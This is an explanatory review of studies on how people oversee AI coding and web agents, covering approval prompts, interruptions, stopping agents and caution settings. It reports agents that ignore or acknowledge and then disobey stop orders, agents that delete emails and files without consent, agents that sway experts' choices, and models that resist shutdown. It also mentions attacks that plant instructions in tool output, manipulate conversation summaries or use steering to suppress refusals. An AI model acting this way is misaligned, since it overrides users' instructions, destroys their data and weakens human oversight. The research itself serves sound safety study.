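The other field evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, but the gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

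Users chose their own mode, so the difference Anthropic found could come from the type of work they did in each mode. As an invented example, suppose serious harm occurs in 8% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of those on side projects, whichever mode is on. If live systems account for 75% of the flagged manual sessions and 20% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the overall rates are 6.25% and 2.4%. These rates almost exactly match Anthropic's, even though the mode has no effect in this example.

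Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand would push the figures in this direction. The bias could also go the other way if people use auto mode to leave agents alone on longer and riskier jobs. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without anyone seeing them, because of the rules that skip prompts. The comparison is useful evidence of which mode ends in more harm, but weak evidence of how well people read the prompts they get.

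### Checks that miss the fault

A clearly dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but often the user would have to look for the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people look when an agent's work contains a hidden error.

Thirty-six people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that failed the supplied checks for another, and code with a silent defect (an error the checks don't catch) for a third. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

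They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people ran checks that could not reveal the defect. In 23 tasks, they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

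In one task, the agent wrote code to total each gym member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. On the shared drive, the generic check is to confirm that free space went up after the agent emptied the bin. That wouldn't expose the harm, but listing whose files are in the bin before the agent empties it could.

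Participants were usually confident in code that still contained the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing it.

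The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to check, but they recognised the defect more often. Every participant saw the results, so the gain might come from practice instead of feedback. Anthropic's testers each encountered only one dangerous command, so they had no chance to learn from earlier ones.

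A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

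Plans can hide errors in much the same way. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and its initial plan was flawed in three of the tasks.

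Most people trusted the plan whether it was good or flawed. Between 75% and 97% of each group rightly trusted the good plans, but only 3% to 27% rightly distrusted the flawed ones. Being able to edit the plan didn't reliably improve their judgement. This measure is a little harsh, because a flawed plan could still work. On a credit card task, the agent succeeded 78% of the time without the user's help, despite its imperfect plan. The success rates are easier to interpret.

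| Task | What could go wrong | No control | Edit the plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | One step of the plan contains two transactions, and the agent does only one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Nothing in the plan, which was correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | The agent chooses an itinerary that doesn't fit the request | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
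| All six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Each form of control helped with the error it gave people a chance to correct, but most people still missed that error. Editing also damaged plans that were already correct. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so people can actively change plans without finding what is wrong with them. For the same reason, the fact that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans may not show that they notice the errors.

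The currency error was also specific to this agent, which could carry out only one action per main step. A tutorial explained this limit, but participants had to remember it to spot the error.

### Displays and explanations that reassure

One possible remedy is to show people more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI interface, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

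In the first, participants used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. People found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

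The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another a written summary linked to screenshots, and the third a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In the aquarium example, the agent might have assumed that the family doesn't qualify for the residents' discount.

| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
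|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The order makes sense, because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. But the first column represents only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

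For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the old one. People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old.

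Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement on the list as met if the agent claimed in its own record to have met it, so a false claim could appear beside a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. They prepared the list by hand, and software that generated it automatically could add its own mistakes.

An agent's explanations can also change what a person thinks is right. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic measured this in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026). According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices about method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each between two reasonable options. The Insider reports that a coin toss decided which option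 the agent would argue for, and that the agent was not allowed to mislead the analyst.

The analysts chose whichever of the two options the agent argued for 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without any influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that users record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Having a view first probably helps, but it didn't stop most of these analysts from switching when the agent disagreed.

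The analysts seem not to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people miss errors. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered only one task and that the researchers deliberately configured the agents to take sides. Agents that aren't configured this way may push less hard for one option.

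The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller. Analysts supported expanding the programme to all farms in 54% of cases when the agent argued for it and 36% when it didn't. If the coin tosses split the 50 analysts about evenly, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The agent may well have improved the work in other ways. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors in their methods, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors.

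When an agent asks for approval, the reason it gives may do more to persuade the user than to help them judge the action. Anthropic keeps these reasons out of its classifier's prompt, but a person reading an approval prompt sees them.

### Which displays and decisions help

People seem to notice errors best when something other than the agent's own account exposes them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily dealt with code that failed its checks, but many missed silent defects. People left fewer errors in a spreadsheet with Sidekick's colour-changing window than with a chat log. Detailed records and tidy summaries are less reliable because they mostly repeat the agent's own account of what it was doing.

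A list of the agent's assumptions is more promising than a list of its steps. It shows users choices they didn't know the agent had made, and participants liked it. But the controlled study found only that it saved time, so users can't yet rely on it to catch more errors.

Whether people notice a problem probably also depends on the kind of decision. A user knows whether a client still needs the renders, but may not know what a long shell command will do. The high rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, and so is the finding that users supply missing context or corrections in nearly a third of Claude Code interruptions. It would make sense to ask people about goals, preferences and consequences, and to have software do most of the screening of individual commands. But people can miss a flawed plan as easily as a dangerous command, and the two rejection rates don't measure how often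 either happens.

For the few actions that still need a person's approval, the prompt could state the effect instead of the command. With "Empty the recycle bin?", the user has to think of checking what is in it. The prompt could instead read "Permanently delete `renders-2023` and 31 files that five colleagues threw away this week?", which includes the result of that check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 tasks where they had produced evidence that exposed it. This gives some support for putting the evidence in the prompt, but most of those participants had gone looking for a particular risk, so they knew what the evidence meant. A user who sees the same evidence in their fortieth prompt of the day might still click yes.

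### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody has yet compared these prompts under conditions close to ordinary work. A good experiment would follow people for several weeks on their own projects and randomly assign each person to one of three prompts: the command alone, the command with the agent's explanation, or the command with an independent report of what it would change. It would also randomly assign whether people were asked before every action or only when a classifier had flagged one, making six groups in total.

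Each person would get one planted dangerous command at a random time, and the harness would refuse to run it whatever they clicked. They would also get one harmless command that looked alarming, such as deleting a large folder that software can rebuild. Without the harmless command, a person who refused everything would look like a perfect reviewer. Random timing would separate the effect of fatigue from the possibility that careless people get through more prompts.

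A study would need about 165 people in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Six groups would need about 1,000 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited for its test. An outside organisation should choose the commands and publish all the results, because the companies that make agents have a stake in the results.

Approval would be worth keeping for irreversible actions if people who saw the effects still caught most of the planted commands after several weeks. If they caught only one in six, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, developers would have little reason to rely on a person's approval to guard against dangerous commands.

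## Do agents follow an intervention once it is made?

A user who notices that the agent on the shared drive is about to make a mistake might type "keep the renders". This saves the folder only if the message reaches the model in time and changes what the agent does next. The intervention can fail in four ways.

| What goes wrong | On the shared drive |
|---|---|
| The message comes too late | The agent has already emptied the bin |
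| The model never reads it | The harness restarts and loses the message |
| The model reads it, but the harness later drops it | The agent leaves the renders alone for an hour, then deletes them after the harness condenses the conversation |
| The model reads it, but the agent carries on | The agent replies that it will keep the renders, then deletes them to reach 200 GB |

To the user, all four may look like an agent that ignores instructions, but they need different remedies.

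### Late and lost messages

An agent can keep working while a person reads and types. If the person spends ten seconds on an objection, an agent as fast as those in the Safety Sentry tests has time for two or three more steps.

Users are more likely to correct an agent in time when it shows its plan before acting. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, the call that ends planning made up 0.1% of tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users cut short. At that point the agent hasn't changed any code, so the user has nothing to undo.

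A message can also be lost before the model reads it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out requirements for harnesses, based mainly on building one called Crewroom. One is that each message the user sends appears in exactly one request to the model. If a harness stores queued messages only in memory, it loses them when it restarts. A message that arrives just as the agent finishes its turn could end up in neither that turn nor the next, or in both. Ordinary software can prevent these failures because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

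### Changing a web task partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested what agents do with messages that reach the model. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and the software for managing a shop. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The later message can be an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a mistake, or a retraction that withdraws a restriction. The request and the message together always amount to the original task, so the existing success checks still apply.

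To decide when to interrupt, the researchers first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. They measured the share of tasks completed within $k$ actions of the message:

$$\mathrm{SR}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to complete task $i$. Success rose quickly up to about ten actions and then levelled off. The table shows final success rates, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for runs that never received the message.

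| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model made some use of the messages, and the gain was largest for revisions, where an agent without the correction was pursuing the wrong goal. But even the best model failed almost half the tasks. Agents might have failed some of these even with the complete request from the start, but no run tested this, so the benchmark can't show how many failures the interruption caused. Zhai and colleagues made that comparison in their simulated tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 did better when it knew the revision from the start.

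One failed run shows how an agent can acknowledge a message without fully acting on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip starts at a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point, recalculated both routes and answered.

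A message can also do harm. Mistral completed 21 of the retraction tasks without the message but failed 10 of those when the message arrived. Some of these failures may be chance, since agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Zou and colleagues measured wasted effort by comparing runs with and without the message. Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but they always increased the amount of generated text, by 38 to 1,699 tokens. Haiku's output grew the most, from 3,896 tokens to 5,595. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, it generated an average of 2,624 more tokens with the message. Retractions saved between 1.7 and 8.1 actions, probably in part because removing a restriction makes a task easier. These counts don't show whether the agent had to undo anything it did before the message.

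The effect of timing is less clear. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42% and DeepSeek's from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models cope well with late messages and smaller ones struggle. However, with 165 tasks, a drop of five or six points is about one standard error. Haiku and DeepSeek also have identical results in the published table on every website at three of the four positions. This suggests a copying error, so Haiku's apparent decline is not reliable evidence.

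In another test, the agent needed three messages to learn the full task. Opus completed 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. The rate rose mostly because Opus had more information. With all three messages, Opus knew everything the task required but still did worse than when a single message completed the request. *SteerSearch* (2026) similarly found that models trained to search for the answer to one fixed question did worse when the question reached them as a series of changing goals.

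All six models in InterruptBench are now several releases old. None of the messages tells the agent to stop, so the results show how well agents change what they are doing, not whether they stop when told to.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

A user might also want to correct a model while it is still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on maths and programming problems. They cut off the model's reasoning $r$ at a chosen point $X$, inserted an update $u$, and had the model $M$ continue to a new answer $a'$:

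$$M(q, r_{:X}, u) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a')$$

Here $q$ is the original question, which the researchers altered so that only the update led to the right answer. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late in the reasoning.

About 80% of the errors after updates involved what the researchers call self-doubt, where the model questioned whether the update was right and went back to the original problem, even though it had been told to expect updates. The researchers then added a sentence in the model's own voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss in accuracy on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on harder maths and programming. But anyone who could insert text into the reasoning could presumably add the same sentence to a false update, so a harness would have to make sure that the sentence accompanies only real user messages.

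In other interruptions, the researchers told models to answer faster. Some models ended their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which cut accuracy by up to 30% on hard problems. GPT-OSS-120B gave up its reasoning in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the smaller 20-billion-parameter version. The researchers also tried to force models to stop reasoning by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning section, which changes what a model is likely to generate next but doesn't stop it from generating. On hard problems, some models then continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in the comments of a program, and produced answers up to ten times as long.

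The models answered single questions without tools. Most were small open models, because commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning midway. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning and had the model reason in its visible answer. The same problems appeared, but the model was much less capable in this setup, so the result is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. A harness that queues messages also avoids inserting text into unfinished reasoning.

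### Instructions that disappear from the conversation

An agent can follow an instruction for an hour and then violate it because the harness has condensed the conversation, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* after an agent reportedly deleted someone's email. They told an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to." Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary and sent a message such as "continue".

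In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

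Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent had the instruction in its newest message, so the loss of the instruction from the summary can't fully explain the deletions. In the one session the paper shows in detail, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam email. If other summaries did the same, the agent may have given that description more weight than the user's instruction.

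Newer models also leave rules out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. Each task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries left out instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

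Condensing an agent's conversation into a summary can drop a rule that the user typed. This is hard for the user to notice, because the work continues normally. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, condensing the conversation more often made little difference to task scores. An agent can recover its progress by reading its own files, but the user's rule may exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness by influencing the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

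A harness can keep instructions from being lost in summaries by storing them separately. Wang and colleagues' summarisers kept 17% of the test instructions on average. When separate software extracted the instructions and attached them after each summary, more than 90% survived. Joshi recommends keeping the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit, and reloading standing rules from their files. Even then, a decision the user made by clicking a button can disappear, because the harness may store it as a tool result instead of a typed message. These methods would preserve the instruction "keep the renders" in the prompt, but the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show that the agent might still not follow it.

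### Asking an agent to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested direct requests to halt. Agents chose their own commands to check a server's disk space, memory and running programs. After the first or second command, they received a notice to issue no more commands and report back. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

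GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. Whether the notice to stop appeared in command output or as a message, they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly what remained of the job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in command output, but always did when it was a message, typically after finishing the work.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output. On a separate simulated task, it stopped in all 20 runs, while each of five other models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most 5 of 20. Obedience at the start of a task didn't predict obedience later. When a server's login notice told agents to stay out, GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time and Gemini in only 11 of 20 runs, although Gemini was more likely than GPT-4o-mini to stop when told to midway through a task.

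Ignoring a notice in command output may be the right behaviour, because attackers plant instructions there too. The 20 runs in which the notice arrived as a message are the most like a user typing "stop", but they used only two old OpenAI models. The commands were also harmless, so finishing them did no damage. The experiments therefore can't establish how often current agents ignore a user's order to stop, but they do show that an agent can acknowledge an order and carry on. Other researchers have found that some models resist being shut down when they have unfinished work.

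### Stopping the process

A message becomes part of the model's prompt, and the model has to interpret it. A stop enforced by the harness doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the model can act only when the harness runs its commands. Munirathinam added software that ended the run as soon as the halt notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs with a notice, across six models, and never ended any of the 60 runs without one. On the same task, agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs. The design nearly guarantees the software's perfect score, so the score mainly confirms that the software worked. The advantage of this approach is that the result no longer depends on which model is running.

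The harness still has to carry out the stop. According to Joshi, after a stop it must not start new tools or send new requests to the model, and it must withdraw any open approval prompts and stop any helper agents. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let another tool start. If an approval prompt stays on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can run an action after the user has stopped the agent.

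Joshi's own harness failed one of these tests. In the mode that runs a single job from the command line, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and made its change. On the shared drive, the user could see that message while the bin was still emptying. The model would later receive the same false report and might base its next steps on files that no longer exist.

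This is one harness, tested by the person who built it, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. The fault can arise because ending the agent's loop doesn't necessarily end a program the agent has already started. The harness has to end that program and anything it launched, then check that they have stopped.

| | Message to the model | Stop enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The model has to receive the message, keep it and follow it | The harness has to end every process it started |
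| What it can guarantee | That the text was in the model's prompt | That the run starts no more actions |
| What it can change | The goal, the method or the limits of the task | Only whether the run continues |
| What it leaves behind | Whatever the agent has done, plus anything it does before it adapts | Whatever the agent has done, perhaps with one action half finished |

Neither can undo a payment, recall an email or restore files that have no other copy. If the agent has started a job on another company's server, the user may need to revoke the agent's credentials or cut its network access, and even that may be too late.

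A message is enough when the agent can safely take a few more steps, as when a user adds a detail to a search. When the next step could be irreversible, the user should first stop the process, check what the agent has already changed, and then give the new instruction. On the shared drive, this would keep the agent from emptying the bin while the model is still processing "keep the renders". If the agent will continue afterwards, the harness should remove its permission to delete that folder, so that protecting the folder doesn't depend on the model still following the message.

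## Does a caution setting hold in new situations?

An operator usually tunes a caution setting on test tasks and relies on it for other tasks. Suppose the IT department tells its agent to ask before deleting anything the user didn't name, and checks that it does so on ten practice folders. The next user may word the request differently, run the agent in another harness, or have a preference for tidiness stored in the agent's memory.

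A caution setting can fail in new situations in two ways. Its level can shift, so that the agent asks less often than it did in the tests. The order of the settings can also change, so that the more cautious of two settings becomes the less cautious one. The operator can correct a shift in level by retuning, but if the order has changed, adjusting the same setting further may make things worse.

### Removing a statement of consent

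*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's restraint depends on wording. The tasks are harmless requests that leave room to go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

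The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. One version included a section headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent was allowed to do, and the other left it out. The files, the rest of the prompt and the scoring rules were identical, so differences between scenarios can't explain the results. Software counted a run as overeager if the agent took at least one forbidden action from a list fixed in advance.

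| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Without the statement, GLM-4.6's behavior changed from acceptable to overeager in 13 scenarios and from overeager to acceptable in none. If the statement made no difference, all 13 changes would go in the same direction about once in 4,000 tries.

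Qu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent given explicit limits stops inferring them and starts matching its actions against the text. If so, a benchmark that states the limits would measure reading instead of judgement. The experiment shows that these agents often misjudge the limits when nobody states them. It is weaker evidence that they stop using judgement when the limits are stated, because the statement also gives them information that would reduce mistakes even if they were still using judgement.

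A prompt that protected only some of the important files could separate the two explanations. An agent that matched text would spare those files and delete the other important ones, while an agent that inferred limits would treat the list as a hint and spare similar files too. Whichever explanation is right, an operator who tests an agent with a careful statement of consent learns little about how it will treat users who don't write one.

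### The same limits on other tasks

The statement helped much less in a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied in request style, files, distractions and possible mistakes. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits, 12.2% with a hint in a project file, and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of scope. The 2.6-point difference between the first and last figures is smaller than one standard error.

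With explicit limits, the agent also overstepped more often in the new scenarios, in about one in eight, compared with none of the 76 original ones. Zero in 76 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.8%, so chance doesn't easily explain the gap, although the two sets may have stated the limits slightly differently. In one run with explicit limits, GLM-4.6 in a different harness deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete".

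The smaller set also gave unstable results. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 21.1% of scenarios on one version of the set and 6.6% on another. Qu, Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on the larger set for general claims and treat the 17-point effect as an upper bound for scenarios that are especially sensitive to consent.

The reported rates are probably too high. Two people re-checked 50 runs, 25 of which the software had flagged. Their published counts and level of agreement imply that both considered only 14 of them overeager. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an agent will overstep at work.

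### Changing the harness

The full study covered about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Even with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rate was 11.8% in Claude Code and 0.2% in OpenHands.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands' habit of asking before it continues, but they had switched off confirmation prompts in all four products, including OpenHands. The difference must come from something else in the harness, such as its standing instructions or the way it lets the model stop and ask. They don't identify which.

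The highest figure, 27.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, is also doubtful. It would mean about 138 overeager runs out of 500, but the published severity points for those runs are too few for that many violations. The harnesses still differ clearly without that figure.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by some of the same researchers, reversed the ranking. It ran the four products with five models, for 10,000 runs in total. Both studies included Sonnet 4.6.

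| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager, first study | Overeager, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands was the most overeager harness with four of the five models, and reached an overeager rate of 57.2% with GLM-5. Unlike the first study, the second used software that favoured types of scenario that had already led an agent to overstep, and added one or two small nudges to each scenario. It also counted a run as overeager if the agent added or removed any file that the scenario didn't call for, even one the user might have welcomed. If OpenHands tends to leave working files behind, this rule alone could account for much of its rise. The search for difficult scenarios is a less likely explanation, because the rate didn't climb as the search went on.

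Qu, Liu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation in their results to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to particular combinations of the two. Both studies suggest that changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. But they differ on which harness is more careful, so an operator who chose OpenHands because of the first study could not count on it being more cautious under different tasks or a different definition of overstepping.

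### Memories that act like settings

Many agents keep notes about a user between sessions, and these notes can change how cautious an agent is without anyone intending it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life change the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool for a work task. In one scenario, the agent merges a large product catalogue and must decide how thoroughly to check the data. Its memory includes the fact that the user skims novels, which is no reason to choose "quick" checks over "comprehensive" ones.

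The 105 scenarios cover five traits, including impatience, thrift and comfort with risk, in fields such as healthcare and finance. For each scenario the researchers listed the tool settings that matter. They then counted the share that moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen with no memory. With $r_b$ for this share when the notes reveal the trait and $r_n$ when they are neutral, the drift is

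$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

If the revealing notes worsen three of the four settings that matter and the neutral notes worsen none, the drift is 0.75. Across eight models, $r_b$ ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and $r_n$ from 0.05 to 0.12.

These figures are worst cases, because a language model rewrote each scenario in up to four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. They don't show how often ordinary notes cause drift. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios, so that no note was written for the task at hand, drift fell from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4 and from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was still well above the drift with neutral notes.

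Real tools have the same weakness. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 publicly listed tools as susceptible. The researchers then tried to cause drift in samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those samples are representative, about 14% of all the tools are susceptible, and the scan missed nearly two fifths of these. In one example, notes about a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a confidential code project public instead of private.

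A memory that the user loves clearing out cupboards might make the agent more likely to choose "delete permanently" over "move to bin" when a tool for the shared drive offers both. The experiment tests only whether memories change values like these, not whether they change which tool an agent chooses.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced $r_b$ from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral notes. A separate filter removed every misleading note from the benchmark, where the notes had nothing to do with the work, but it kept only 61% of the relevant notes in 50 harder cases. An operator who wants a predictable caution setting could switch memory off for tools that can do serious harm, but the agent would then have to ask for information it previously had in memory.

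### The same steering strength in chat and in an agent

Activation steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt contains, so it might seem less sensitive to these changes. Yet researchers usually choose the strength using single chat replies, and an agent's prompt is full of tool descriptions and earlier results. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the two settings by trying many strengths in each. The vectors either induced a behaviour or suppressed refusals. For each one, Pinto estimated the midpoint $m$, the strength that produces half the full effect, and calculated the shift

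$$d\mathrm{EC}_{50} = m_{\text{agent}} - m_{\text{chat}}$$

A negative shift means the agent needs less steering than the chat model did. The table leaves out two cases that failed Pinto's validity checks.

| Model and vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent's midpoint as a share of chat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inducing | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, inducing | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
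| OLMo-2-7B, suppressing | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inducing | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inducing | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

In the fitted curves, the response levelled off at nearly the same height in chat and in the agent. Pinto doesn't conclude that steering can achieve as much in an agent as in chat, because a vector that suppresses refusals can end at the same low level regardless of how many refusals there were at first. An operator who reused a steering strength from chat would usually steer the agent harder than intended. Llama shifted in the opposite direction, but under a stricter analysis the shift was no longer clearly different from zero.

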